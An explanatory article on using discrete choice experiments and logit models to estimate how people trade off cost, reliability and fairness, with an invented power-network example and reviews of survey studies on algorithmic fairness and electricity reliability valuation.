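# Eliciting how people trade off cost, reliability and fairness in automated decisions

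## What a choice experiment measures and what a value model does with it

A discrete choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose between options whose features the researcher varies. The researcher infers from these choices how much of one feature people would give up to get more of another. Market researchers, transport planners and health economists use the method. It also suits automated decisions, because a program that ranks options needs the trade-offs as numbers.

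A planner at an electricity network has to rank several investment plans. Her engineers can estimate how much each plan would add to the monthly bill, how long the average household would be without power, and how much worse service would be in the poorest-served districts. They cannot estimate how much reliability or fairness the public would trade for a lower bill, and she needs to know that to rank the plans, unless one is better on every count.

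### Three plans for a network

The plans below are an invention, and so is every number attached to them. Three attributes (the features that describe an option) are enough to set them apart:

- *C*, the rise in the monthly bill in dollars, with levels (the values an attribute takes in the survey) from 0 to 10;
- *R*, the average hours without power in a year, from 1 to 5;
- *G*, the fairness gap, from 0 to 8: the extra hours without power in the worst-served tenth of districts compared with the average.

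Each question in the survey, or choice task, shows a respondent two or more plans and asks for a choice. Suppose the answers lead to this formula for utility, the number that represents how attractive a plan is to a person:

V = −0.10C − 0.20R − 0.05G

The three multipliers are the coefficients. Each gives the change in utility from one more unit of its attribute, and all three are negative because nobody wants a higher bill, a longer outage or a wider gap.

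| Plan | Bill rise *C* ($ a month) | Outage *R* (hours a year) | Fairness gap *G* (hours) | Utility *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 6 | −1.30 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 8 | −1.40 |
| C | 8 | 3 | 1 | −1.45 |

Plan A is the cheapest. Under it, the average household loses three hours of service a year, and the worst-served tenth of districts lose nine. Plan B reduces the average loss to two hours, but the worst-served districts lose ten. Plan C has the same average loss as Plan A, but the worst-served districts lose four hours.

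### From utility to a probability of choice

In real surveys, respondents don't always pick Plan A, even though it has the highest *V*. People care about things the researcher didn't record, and they misread questions or waver. Random utility theory collects all of this in an error term, ε. The utility a person acts on is U = V + ε, and the person picks the plan with the highest U. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to the psychologist Thurstone, who used it in 1927 to explain how people compare stimuli.

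Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* treats a choice as fully determined by observed and unobserved factors. The word "random" refers to the unobserved factors, and probability is needed only because the researcher can't see them.

For two plans the derivation is short. A respondent chooses A over B when V_A + ε_A is larger than V_B + ε_B, which is the same as saying that ε_B is smaller than ε_A + d, where d = V_A − V_B. To get a probability out of this, the researcher has to assume a distribution for the errors. The logit model assumes that the errors are independent and that each falls below a value y with probability exp(−exp(−y)). Most textbooks now call this the Gumbel or extreme value distribution (McFadden's paper has it under the name Weibull). Then:

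1. Hold ε_A fixed at y. The probability that ε_B is below y + d is exp(−exp(−(y + d))).
2. Average this over all values of y, weighting each by its density, exp(−y) × exp(−exp(−y)).
3. Substitute t = exp(−y). The average becomes the integral of exp(−t(1 + exp(−d))) for t from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + exp(−d)).

So the two-option logit is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B)))

Plan A leads Plan B by 0.10, which gives a probability of 0.525, and leads Plan C by 0.15, which gives 0.537. The numbers are invented to make these choices close.

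The choice of error distribution is partly a matter of convenience. Normal errors, which Thurstone used, lead to the probit model, whose probabilities have no simple formula when there are more than a few options. The logit model has a simple formula for any number of plans. The probability of choosing a plan is exp(V) for that plan divided by the sum of exp(V) over all the plans on offer. When A, B and C are offered together, the shares are about 36, 33 and 31 percent.

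The drawback of this convenience is that the ratio between two plans' shares depends only on those two plans, whatever else is on the list. Economists call this property independence from irrelevant alternatives. In McFadden's example, people split evenly between a bicycle and a pony. If a second bicycle of another color is added, one expects the pony to keep half the choices and the bicycles to share the rest, but the logit gives each a third. In the network example, if Plan A is listed again with a trivial change of route, the predicted share of Plan B drops from 47.5 percent to about 31 percent. The utilities don't change, so this is a problem for a planner who reads the shares as a forecast of public support, but not for one who only ranks plans by *V*.

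The 0.525 is ambiguous in another way. It could mean that a typical person would choose Plan A in 52.5 percent of repeated tasks, or that 52.5 percent of people would always choose it and the rest never would. McFadden points out that the two accounts are formally equivalent when each person makes a single choice. To tell them apart, researchers need repeated choices from the same people and a model that lets coefficients differ between people, such as the mixed logit.

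The researcher estimates the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the recorded choices most probable under the formula. A respondent who picks Plan B over Plan A makes the values above slightly less plausible, and a few thousand choices usually narrow the range of plausible values a good deal.

### What an hour is worth, and why scale drops out

A coefficient of −0.20 on outage hours means little until it is compared with the coefficient on the bill. Cutting the outage by one hour raises utility by 0.20, and adding a dollar to the monthly bill lowers it by 0.10, so a person could pay 0.20 / 0.10 = $2 more a month for that hour and be as well off as before. This ratio is the person's willingness to pay, the money they would give up for one unit of improvement. For an hour off the fairness gap, it is 0.05 / 0.10 = $0.50 a month.

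The same calculation appears in almost every applied study. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying patient preferences for inpatient pharmacist consultation*, surveyed patients at six hospitals in Sichuan, China, and analyzed 320 valid responses. Seeing an associate chief pharmacist rather than a lower-ranked one had a coefficient of 0.182, and each yuan of cost had a coefficient of −0.036. Dividing the first by the second and reversing the sign gives about 5 yuan per session. (The sign is reversed because patients prefer a higher-ranked pharmacist but a lower cost. In the network example both attributes are undesirable, so the signs cancel.) The estimate is about as large as the full difference between the only two prices in the survey, 10 and 15 yuan. It is only as reliable as the cost coefficient, which is based on that single difference.

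Ratios have a second advantage, which is that they don't depend on scale, or how consistently people choose. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, writes the logit with an explicit scale parameter μ that multiplies every utility. As μ approaches zero, the observed attributes stop mattering and all options become equally likely. As μ grows without limit, people always choose the option with the highest utility. The data reveal only the products of μ and the coefficients, so a population with strong tastes that answers carelessly can produce the same choices as one with mild tastes that answers carefully.

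Suppose the planner runs her survey again with hurried respondents and gets −0.05, −0.10 and −0.025. The more natural interpretation is that this group makes the same trade-offs but answers more noisily, not that it cares half as much about outages. Plan A now beats Plan B with probability 0.512 instead of 0.525, but avoiding an hour of outage is still worth 0.10 / 0.05 = $2, because μ multiplies both coefficients in the ratio and cancels. Comparing raw coefficients across surveys is therefore a mistake unless there is reason to think the scales are equal, whereas comparing willingness to pay is at least meaningful.

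Utility has no natural zero either. Adding 10 to every plan's score leaves the differences between plans unchanged, so the choice probabilities stay the same. Only those differences are meaningful, so Plan A's score of −1.30 does not mean that people dislike it. Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though nobody can estimate it separately, and that it matters again when someone uses the model to predict how real people will choose.

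### Why ask people instead of watching them

Economists have traditionally preferred to learn about tastes from what people actually buy (revealed preference), and they long distrusted answers to hypothetical questions (stated preference). Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train (2019) recount the history in *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation*. In 1931 Thurstone proposed asking people how many pairs of shoes, together with six hats, would be as good as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes. Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch, who were in the audience, criticized the idea, and economists made little use of it for some forty years. The method recovered in the 1980s, when researchers stopped asking people to rate attributes and began showing them menus to choose from, as a market does.

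One reason to ask people about hypothetical choices is that a plan does not exist yet, but this reason is weaker than it looks, because people's existing choices can help predict how they will respond to something new. McFadden gives an example in Access Magazine. While San Francisco's BART rail system was under construction, his team modeled how individual travelers chose among the ways of travel they already had, and forecast that BART would carry 6.3 percent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. Nobody had ridden BART yet, but people had been trading off travel time, fares and walking distance for years. McFadden says the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, since his team overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. He also thinks well-structured hypothetical choices have since made forecasts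 for new products much better.

The planner has no existing behavior to observe that bears on *G*. Buying a backup battery reveals something about how a household values *R*, but no purchase reveals what it would pay to narrow the gap between other people's districts and the average. Manski (2025) states this as a proposition in *What is the general Welfare?* He assumes that a person always prefers a better outcome for themselves, whatever the distribution across society, and that no single person's action can shift that distribution. Then rational people living under a given policy choose exactly as self-centered people would, however much they care about equity. Someone willing to pay $4 a month to close the gap buys the same battery as a neighbor who would pay nothing. Manski concedes that small donations to large charities don't fit this result, so the assumptions can't hold everywhere,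 but they seem about right for household electricity, because one family's consumption doesn't change the fairness gap.

The proposition covers only choices made under a policy, not choices between policies. Manski notes that the same person, if acting as the planner, might well sacrifice some personal prosperity for a fairer distribution. A choice task asks the respondent to imagine being the planner, because picking Plan C means picking it for everyone. Manski therefore expects to learn more about such preferences from stated choices than from revealed ones, and he sees a huge advantage in the researcher not being "limited by what nature offers".

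Ben-Akiva and colleagues judge stated preference methods mainly by whether they predict what people go on to buy, and they describe the methods as controversial for goods that have no market. The fairness gap has no market, so if a survey values it at $0.50 an hour when the true value is $0.20, no sales figures will reveal the error. Blass, Lach and Manski (2008), in *Using Elicited Choice Probabilities to Estimate Random Utility Models*, also observe that respondents usually know less about a hypothetical option than they would about a real one. They instead ask for the probability of choosing each option, which lets people express their uncertainty, and they applied this method to preferences for electricity reliability in Israel.

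### What a value model adds

A value model is a formula or trained model that gives each plan a score meant to represent what people want. The simplest one is the utility formula itself, applied to plans that no respondent saw. Its output is easier to read in dollars. Compared with Plan A, Plan B costs $2 more a month, saves an hour of outage worth $2, and widens the fairness gap by two hours, a loss of $1, so it is worth $1 less overall. Plan C costs $4 more than Plan A and narrows the gap by five hours, worth $2.50, so it is worth $1.50 less overall. Converting to dollars means dividing by the bill coefficient, which cancels the scale, so these figures would still hold if the survey were noisier.

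If the value of fairness were more than $0.80 per hour off the gap instead of $0.50, Plan C would move from last place to first. An error of just over 30 cents in one estimated ratio would therefore reverse the planner's decision, which is why the wording of the attributes, the choice of questions and the treatment of people who ignore *G* altogether matter so much.

The other kind of value model is a trained scorer, which AI developers call a reward model. People compare two outputs, and a neural network learns to give the preferred one a higher score. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, shows that the standard version is a binary logit, with the difference between two learned scores in place of V_A − V_B, and that developers also fit it by maximum likelihood. A network with very many parameters replaces the three coefficients. It can pick up patterns that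 a straight-line formula misses, such as a tenth hour of outage hurting more than the second, but nobody can read a price per hour directly off its parameters.

Both kinds are limited by the comparisons behind them. Rawat stresses that such data determine only differences in score, and only over the range of options that people compared. In the network survey, the bill never rises by more than $10. The formula will still score a plan that adds $25, subtracting 2.5 for the bill, with no indication that the increase is outside the surveyed range. An AI system that generates hundreds of plans may well produce some like that.

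## What earlier studies of automated decisions found

The planner can draw on earlier studies to help estimate the value of fairness. In recent years several research groups have asked members of the public to weigh fairness, accuracy, speed or cost against one another in decisions that an algorithm makes. None of them asked about electricity, and their results seem at first to conflict. It helps to separate the studies into two kinds. Some are experiments that estimate a rate of exchange, such as how many points of accuracy people would give up for a given reduction in inequality, and a formula like the planner's needs such a rate. Others are surveys that only establish which of two goals most people put first.

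### Accuracy against fairness

In the largest of these experiments, *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) surveyed 9,030 American adults. Each respondent saw ten pairs of decision-makers, human or algorithmic. In one version the decision-makers chose which defendants to jail before trial, and in the other they chose which applicants got a bank loan. Three percentages described each decision-maker: the rate of crime among released defendants (or of default on loans), the false positive rate for white people, and the false positive rate for minority people. A false positive is a low-risk person wrongly jailed or refused a loan. Bansak and Paulson defined unfairness as the absolute difference between the two false positive rates.

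They fitted a straight line instead of a logit, so each coefficient is the change in the probability of choice from one more percentage point:

| Attribute | Bail | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | −0.011 | −0.043 |
| False positive rate, minority people | −0.008 | −0.036 |
| False positive rate, white people | −0.006 | −0.026 |
| Difference between the two rates | −0.002 | −0.008 |

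Bansak and Paulson conclude that respondents gave fairness the least weight. In the bail version, respondents valued closing a 20-point gap about as much as lowering both false positive rates by three points.

I don't think the last row reflects all of people's concern for fairness, because respondents also gave more weight to errors against minority people than to errors against white people.

 

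Both concerns show up together if one rewrites the loan coefficients in terms closer to the planner's, as an average error rate and a gap in which minority applicants do worse:

1. Raising both false positive rates by one point lowers the probability of choice by 0.026 + 0.036 = 0.062.
2. Widening the gap by one point around a fixed average raises the minority rate by half a point (−0.018), lowers the white rate by half a point (+0.013) and adds a point of difference (−0.008). The total is −0.013.
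3. A point of gap therefore counts for 0.013 / 0.062, or about 0.21, of a point of average error.

The bail coefficients give the same 0.21.

Americans seemed to favour fairness more in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States* (Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues, 2025). Respondents chose between two kinds of algorithm for lending, insurance or healthcare. An "equal treatment" algorithm ignores characteristics such as sex and race and is more accurate, but it misclassifies a disadvantaged group more often. An "equal impact" algorithm closes that gap but makes more mistakes overall. In the first experiment, 1,975 people made twelve choices each and picked equal impact 53.5 percent of the time. Support fell from 65 percent when equal impact was 5 points less accurate to 56 percent at 10 points and 39 percent at 20. It rose with the size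 of the gap that equal impact would close, from 47 percent at 5 points to 61 percent at 20. Dividing the slope for the gap by the slope for accuracy implies that respondents valued closing one point of the gap as much as a little over half a point of accuracy.

Mourali and colleagues worried that respondents hadn't understood the percentages, so they ran a second experiment on loans with 594 people, using counts instead. In one condition, the equal treatment algorithm wrongly denied loans to 5 of every 100 qualified men and 25 of every 100 qualified women. Support for equal impact fell from 83 percent when it reduced accuracy by 2 points to 15 percent when it reduced accuracy by 15 points. They dropped the 20-point condition because a typing error had put one wrong-denial rate at 917 percent. The logit coefficients imply that respondents would give up about 0.46 points of accuracy to narrow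 the gap between men and women by one point. This is close to the result of the first experiment and more than twice the figure from Bansak and Paulson's data.

In the first experiment, the estimated probability of choosing equal impact differed widely by party, at 66 percent for Democrats, 54 percent for independents and 33 percent for Republicans. Most of this gap came from different starting preferences rather than different trade-offs. Losing accuracy deterred both parties about equally, although a larger disadvantage affected Republicans' choices less than Democrats'. Bansak and Paulson found a similar but weaker pattern, in which Republicans gave equal weight to errors against white and minority people, while Democrats gave clearly more weight to errors against minorities.

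### Speed, transparency and cost

Governments often adopt algorithms to save time. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) studied how much accuracy people would give up for a faster decision on welfare benefits. In their first study, 987 Americans rated 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). For the roughly half who answered from their own perspective, getting a decision one week sooner made up for 2.4 percentage points more false rejections. In a second study, of 1,462 people in Britain, the figure was 5 points per week.

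The two results are similar when time saved is measured as a share of the normal wait. The Americans read that the normal wait was eight weeks and the Britons that it was four, so a week was an eighth of the wait in one study and a quarter in the other. For each 1 percent off the wait, the rates are 0.19 points for the Americans and 0.20 for the Britons. Dong and colleagues then ran a proper choice experiment, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs described in percentages, and again found about 0.2. The figures aren't exactly comparable, because in the last experiment "10 percent more" false rejections meant 33 percent instead of 30. Still, their similarity suggests that people valued time saved as a share of the normal wait and not by the week.

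Bansak and Paulson's survey also shows signs of this habit. The percentages ran from 10 to 50 in the bail version and from 0 to 10 in the loan version. The loan coefficients are about four times as large, so moving across the whole range of an attribute had nearly the same effect in both versions.

German respondents also seem to have judged numbers relative to the others they were shown. König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception*, ran two choice experiments with more than 3,000 people on algorithms that predict burglaries or skin cancer. In each task, respondents could choose one of two algorithms or neither. The algorithms differed in the share of cases they caught, in transparency, in whether the people concerned had a say in the design, and in running costs of 6, 12 or 18 euros per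 household a year. Respondents who saw algorithms that caught 5 to 15 percent of cases were no more inclined to reject them than respondents who saw algorithms that caught 85 to 95 percent.

König and colleagues used a multinomial logit, the same kind of model as the planner's. In the burglary study, each additional percentage point of cases caught added about 0.15 to utility, and respondents valued giving the police insight into how the algorithm works as much as catching 4.5 percentage points more cases. Across both experiments, transparency was worth about 4 points when the algorithms caught few cases and more than 6 when they caught most. Respondents valued an audit by independent experts no more than basic insight by the agency using the system, so it is doubtful that they were valuing the actual protection.

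*Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also includes a monetary cost. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person. The researchers showed 358 Americans pairs of methods for settling such disagreements, and each method was either free or added a small cost, such as $5 on an airline ticket. Respondents chose a human expert in 79.5 percent of the pairs that offered one, and a random draw in only 27.9 percent. They generally preferred the free option, by 22.5 percentage points, but cost made no significant difference in three high-stakes tasks (detecting tumors, giving access to preventive care and putting employees on probation). A cost coefficient close to zero can produce a very large estimate of willingness to pay even if nobody would pay that much.

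### Surveys that only find a winner

In the most recent study, *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) gave each of 777 Americans one of four scenarios and a choice of four options described in words. The options ranged from a system that "strongly favors brunettes" but is otherwise correct to one that favors nobody but is highly incorrect. Two of the options put accuracy first, and the share of people choosing either of them was 80 percent for prison sentences, 78 percent for medical insurance, 75 percent for mortgages and 68 percent for hiring. On a quick reading, these results suggest that the public cares little about fairness.

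These percentages can't be used to estimate a coefficient. The options have no numbers, so it is unclear how inaccurate "highly incorrect" is, and each respondent made only one choice on this trade-off. Even a respondent who cares a great deal about bias could reasonably refuse a system that is highly incorrect for everyone.

A choice experiment can leave the planner in a similar position if it varies principles instead of quantities. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested eleven ethical principles on 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. Privacy, justice and fairness, and transparency ranked highest, while sustainability and solidarity ranked low, and the order varied by country and application. The largest of the four groups they identified, 47 percent of respondents, showed no specific preference for any principle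 except responsibility. Fairness therefore ranked near the top on average even though nearly half the respondents showed no specific preference for it.

People's answers to direct questions can also contradict their choices. After the ten pairs, Bansak and Paulson asked respondents to rank three goals. In the bail version, 26 percent put equal false positive rates first and 20 percent put low false positive rates first, the reverse of what their choices implied. Bansak and Paulson suggest that people may support fairness more in principle than in practice, or may have felt expected to endorse it.

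### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies presented fairness. Bansak and Paulson's respondents had to work out the fairness gap by subtracting one percentage from another. Mourali and colleagues stated the disadvantage outright and called the fairer option "equal impact", a name that appeals to a principle, so it isn't surprising that their respondents gave the gap more weight. Bansak and Paulson checked whether people who spent longer on the survey, or who had a college degree, gave the gap more weight, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence that the subtraction wasn't too much work, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how respondents would have behaved if the survey had displayed the gap itself.

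Bosri and colleagues defined bias in their survey as favoring one group because that wording sounded less negative. This influenced some respondents. One wrote that "favoring one group is better than marginalizing the group", although the two can have the same effect. Others considered any wrong result unfair, so to them the more accurate option was also the fairer one.

Differences in stakes explain less than one might expect about how people trade accuracy against fairness. People traded them at the same rate for bail and loans. Mourali and colleagues found no significant differences in the effects of the attributes they tested across lending, insurance and healthcare, and the four scenarios of Bosri and colleagues didn't differ significantly on this trade-off either. Context mattered much more when privacy was involved. When people weighed bias against the risk that an employee could find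 out whether a person's sensitive data had gone into the system, 76 percent put fairness first in hiring, where the sensitive fact was a criminal record, but only 40 percent did so for mortgages.

Whether respondents are themselves affected seems to matter, and the best evidence comes from the welfare studies by Dong and colleagues. People who were claiming benefits rated the AI program an average of 5.9 points lower than other people did in the American study, and 5.7 points lower in the British one. In the choice experiment, where every option was an AI program, claimants gave speed about half the weight that non-claimants did, even though claimants were the ones waiting for the money. They also gave accuracy about 9 percent less weight.

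When Dong and colleagues asked each group to answer as the other would, non-claimants overestimated claimants' acceptance of AI by 6.4 points in the American study and by 4.2 points in the British one, even though the British study paid for accurate predictions. Having claimed other benefits in the past, or knowing a claimant, made no detectable difference. British claimants, by contrast, predicted non-claimants' answers with no significant bias. The planner therefore can't ask well-served households to answer for badly served ones, and a representative sample will consist mostly of well-served ones.

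### What a new survey can borrow

The planner can use these results as a prior, a guess at the coefficients that she makes before the survey and uses to choose its questions. She can safely assume the signs of the coefficients, because people dislike errors, delays and gaps between groups. She can also reasonably expect a point of gap to count for less than a point of average performance. In the American experiments, the ratio was between about 0.2 and 0.55. If an hour of average outage is worth $2 a month, as in the invented formula, an hour of gap would be worth between $0.40 and $1.10.

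Even this range is too narrow. Those experiments measured the gap between two groups, while the planner measures how far the worst-served tenth falls below the average. With two groups of equal size, the distance from the average is half the distance between the groups, so the same preference would give each hour twice the value, up to about $2.20. But a tenth of districts is a smaller group, and none of these studies tested whether people care less about a gap that affects fewer people. Plan C overtakes Plan A at $0.80, well inside the range, so the existing evidence doesn't show which of the two plans is better. It does give the planner a reason to include questions that separate people who value an hour of gap at $0.40 from those who value it at $2.

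People are also likely to differ widely. In the second experiment of Mourali and colleagues, respondents' baseline support for equal impact had a standard deviation of about 2.4 on the logit scale, while raising the disparity from 4 to 20 points shifted support by only 1.9.

Raw coefficients from earlier studies make poor priors, because they depend on scale and apparently also on the range of numbers shown. A small pilot is a better source, and König and colleagues took their priors from a pre-test with 87 students. The planner also should not carry over people's feelings about algorithms themselves. Bansak and Paulson's respondents chose the human more often than an equally good algorithm, by 7.6 percentage points for bail and 4.3 for loans. If the planner labels a plan as the work of an AI, respondents may similarly penalize it for reasons unrelated to bills or outages.

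The difference in subject matter also limits how far these findings apply to infrastructure. A false positive wrongs an identifiable person, often in a setting where race is a concern, whereas a long outage in a remote district may be due to distance or terrain, and people may not see it as an injustice. The studies also don't provide a usable dollar value for fairness. Where they included money, it was the cost of running an algorithm or settling a disagreement between models, so the planner has to get dollar values from surveys about infrastructure.

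## What people will pay for reliable and fairly shared infrastructure

Part of Australia's electricity planning relies on a value model built from a choice experiment. The Australian Energy Regulator (AER) surveys households about power cuts, converts their answers into dollars per kilowatt-hour of lost supply, and publishes the figures for network companies to use when justifying spending. Its 2024 survey covered 3,600 households, and 2,323 businesses answered a separate version. The survey includes two of the planner's three attributes, the bill and the outages, so she can also use it to check the invented numbers.

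### What an hour without power is worth

Each household completed eight choice tasks, for 28,800 choices in all. Each task offered three versions of a year with two unexpected outages. The versions differed in how long each outage lasted, when it happened, whether it affected only the local area, and the size of the monthly discount ($0, $4, $8 or $18, in Australian dollars). One version was always the baseline, with two local one-hour outages on winter weekdays, outside peak times, and no discount.

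The consultants who analyzed the answers fitted a plain logit. In Synergies Economic Consulting's *Value of Customer Reliability* (2024), the coefficient on the discount is 0.061 per dollar a month. Dividing each duration coefficient by 0.061 and dropping the sign gives the discount that would make up for a longer outage:

| Length of each outage | Coefficient | Discount that makes up for it ($ a month) | Per extra hour since the row above |
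|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0 (reference) | – | – |
| 3 hours | −0.702 | 11.51 | 5.75 |
| 6 hours | −1.159 | 19.00 | 2.50 |
| 12 hours | −1.469 | 24.08 | 0.85 |

Each of the second and third hours costs a household almost seven times as much as each of the last six. Presumably much of the disruption comes early, when people have to abandon what they were doing.

This pattern is visible only because Synergies gave each duration its own coefficient. The planner's formula has a single coefficient for all hours. If she set it by drawing a straight line from the one-hour value to the twelve-hour value, it would be $2.19 an hour. At that rate, shortening twelve-hour outages to six hours would be worth about $13, and shortening three-hour outages to one hour about $4. The survey's figures are about $5 and $11.50, so the straight line ranks the two projects in the wrong order.

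Her formula also uses total outage hours per year, and every household in the survey has two outages a year, so the values per hour of annual outage are half those in the last column. They fall from $2.88 to $0.42 as outages get longer. Her flat $2 is reasonable for short outages but far too high for long ones.

The dollar figures are less certain than their small standard errors suggest. The values for six-hour and twelve-hour outages are extrapolations, because both are above $18, the largest discount offered. Households also chose the baseline more often than its features explain, so the model includes a constant of 0.470, worth $7.70 a month, to account for this. If the constant reflects a real reluctance to change, households would want about $19 a month to accept three-hour outages. If they picked the familiar option just to get through the survey, the constant should be left out, and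 the figure is $11.50.

A discount also measures what people would accept for worse service, but the planner wants to know what they would pay for better service. Lewers' *Customer Values Research Report* (2024), a study for the Victorian network AusNet, lists several reasons why people tend to ask for more than they would pay, including loss aversion and a belief that reliable supply is the company's responsibility.

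### How the regulator sets the base value

Every option in the choice tasks includes two outages, so the choices can't show what a household would pay to have none. To estimate that amount, the AER uses contingent valuation, which means asking people directly what they would pay for a described change, in this case avoiding both baseline outages.

1. Respondents say whether they would pay a given amount, drawn at random from $2 to $11 a month.
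2. Those who say yes see double the amount, and those who say no see half.
3. Everyone then states the most they would pay.
4. People who name more than $32 a month, roughly the cost of a backup power system, say whether they would buy such a system at that price. The AER counts no answer above $32.

The average was $4.92 a month. Adding the result from the choice tasks makes avoiding two three-hour outages worth about $16.40.

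People who live comfortably would pay $5.69 to avoid the baseline outages, while those who can't meet basic expenses would pay $3.92. Synergies takes this gap as a sign that the survey works, since economic theory predicts that people with more money will pay more. The gap is also a problem for a planner who cares about fairness, because a lower figure may reflect a tight budget rather than a smaller need for power.

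The choice model leaves out such differences because it uses the same coefficients for everyone in a segment. Synergies fitted it separately to twelve segments, defined by climate and remoteness. The discount that makes up for twelve-hour outages ranges from about $19 to $28 across these segments.

### From survey answers to investment decisions

The AER's *Values of customer reliability* (2024) combines the dollar amounts with the electricity that customers would have used during an outage and how often each type of outage occurs. Suppose a household uses half a kilowatt-hour every hour (an invented figure). The two baseline outages would then cut off one kilowatt-hour of supply, and avoiding them is worth $4.92 a month, or $59 a year. On the same assumption, avoiding twelve-hour outages is worth only $29 per kilowatt-hour. The published value, which is $41.48 per kilowatt-hour for households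 across the national market, therefore depends on the mix of outages as well as on what people want.

To apply the AER's value, a network company estimates how much lost supply a project would prevent. Preventing the loss of 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year would be worth about $2.1 million a year, which the company compares with the project's cost. The AER lists uses including regulatory investment tests, long-term system plans, reliability targets, and schemes that tie a network's rewards to its outage record. TasNetworks' *Chapel Street Substation 11kV Switchgear Replacement*, for example, cites the AER's values in a case for replacing equipment. Rule 8.12 of the National Electricity Rules requires the values to be fit for such purposes, and the AER must update them at least every five years. The survey covers outages of up to twelve hours. For longer outages, the AER's *Value of Network Resilience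 2024* (2024) uses multiples of the same values, with a cap for households that reflects the cost of backup power.

Official values can still change sharply from one survey to the next. Between 2019 and 2024 the residential value rose by 43 percent after inflation, although willingness to pay to avoid the baseline outages rose by only 16 percent. One reason is that the AER used a new data source and got a lower estimate of the electricity households lose in an outage. For very large industrial sites the value dropped from $142 to $12 in 2024 dollars, partly because a different mix of businesses answered.

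The survey doesn't measure fairness. Respondents saw whether an outage was local or widespread, but not whether the same districts were affected every time. Because the value per hour falls as outages get longer, a planner who used it alone would shorten short outages first, which could disadvantage the worst-served districts if their outages are long. Respondents were judging outages in their own homes, so their answers don't show how they would divide improvements between districts.

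### Studies that value distribution

The clearest estimates of what people will pay for fair distribution come from research on wind farms. In *Achieving distributional justice in onshore wind power projects*, Iwata, Hiroki and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,016 residents of 14 prefectures in Japan. Each respondent chose six times between two wind projects and no project. The projects differed in who ran them, how many households they could power, what they contributed to the community, and the size of a monthly levy, which ranged from 200 to 1,000 yen.

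On average, residents would pay 233 yen more a month for a project run by the local government than for one run by an outside company, and 203 yen more if local residents, businesses or non-profits ran it. A contribution of money, or of staff and knowledge, was worth about 80 yen. Powering 100,000 households instead of 10,000 was worth only 58 yen on average, but respondents disagreed. About a third put a negative value on larger carbon savings, perhaps because they expected a larger wind farm.

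Iwata and colleagues treat local ownership as a measure of fairness because it keeps profits and jobs in the area. The measure is imperfect, since people may also favor local ownership because they trust their local government more than a distant company or expect to benefit themselves. For the 20 percent of respondents most opposed to wind power, neither ownership nor community contributions made a significant difference. The experiment did not include reliability as an attribute.

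*Infrastructure Decision Preferences and the Influence of Social Justice Education* comes closer to the planner's problem, because its researchers fed people's choices back into a planning model. The experiment asked 53 students, nearly all of them graduate engineers, to choose between pairs of maps showing ways to bring electricity to a developing country. Some plans gave basic access to more people, and others gave more power to densely populated places. The planning model that drew the maps scores a plan by adding up, over all places,

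p × (ρ^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)

where p is a place's population, ρ is its electricity consumption per person, and α is the planner's aversion to inequality, from 0 to just under 1. In this formula, one more kilowatt-hour is worth ρ^(−α). If people in a city use four times as much as people in a village, an extra kilowatt-hour is worth 4^α times as much in the village. At α = 0 the two are equal, and at α = 0.5 the village's is worth twice as much.

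The researchers used a logit model to estimate α for each student from 36 choices. In the larger of two courses, the average α was 0.79 before any teaching on social justice, which makes a kilowatt-hour in the village worth three times one in the city. Higher values of α led the planning model to produce plans with more rural transmission lines and more small local grids running on solar power and diesel.

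After the course, the students' median α had risen from 0.89 to 0.99, so a planner would have to decide whether to use people's preferences from before or after they thought about the subject. The budget was fixed and the maps had no prices, so α doesn't show what anyone would pay for equality.

A Texas study gives a reason to be careful about using what people will pay as a measure of what they need. *Watt's the Price of Keeping the Lights On?* surveyed 1,500 residents three months after Winter Storm Uri left millions of Texans without power in February 2021. Respondents chose between policies that differed in electricity price, length of future outages and type of investment. On average, they would pay 3.9 US cents more per kilowatt-hour to avoid a twelve-hour blackout, an increase of about 45 percent on the 2019 price.

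| Experience of the storm | Willingness to pay to avoid a twelve-hour blackout (US cents per kWh) |
|---|---|
| No outage | 5.2 |
| Outage shorter than average | 4.0 |
| Outage longer than average (over 46 hours) | 2.2 |

The researchers compared households with and without outages on 16 characteristics, including income and political views, and found no significant differences, so the storm probably explains much of the pattern. They attribute the pattern to lost trust. People with the longest outages were more likely to blame power companies and weak oversight, and 52 percent of them thought energy producers should pay for improvements.

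The coefficients fit this explanation. Households with the longest outages have almost the same coefficient on outages as those with none (−1.51 and −1.55), but their coefficient on cost is more than twice as large (−0.90 and −0.39). The worst-hit households seem to have disliked outages about as much as the others did, but objected more to paying. A value model that treats their low willingness to pay as a low need for reliability would direct money away from them. A similar problem arises in the study by Dong and colleagues, where welfare claimants gave speed less weight than other people did.

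### Reliability and fairness priced together

The best dollar evidence on both reliability and fairness comes from Victoria, where three electricity networks commissioned surveys to support their spending proposals. NTF's *Customer Valuation Of Service Improvements* (2021) asked 2,197 households what they would pay in total for better service, then used choice tasks to divide the total between improvements. Households valued reliability in the worst-served areas at $28.31 per kilowatt-hour, compared with the Australian Energy Regulator's 2019 value of $21.43 for the reliability of their own supply. NTF concluded that residential customers would pay more to reduce inequity than to improve their own supply, although the two figures come from different surveys and methods. In the mostly urban CitiPower network, the value for worst-served areas was slightly below the regulator's.

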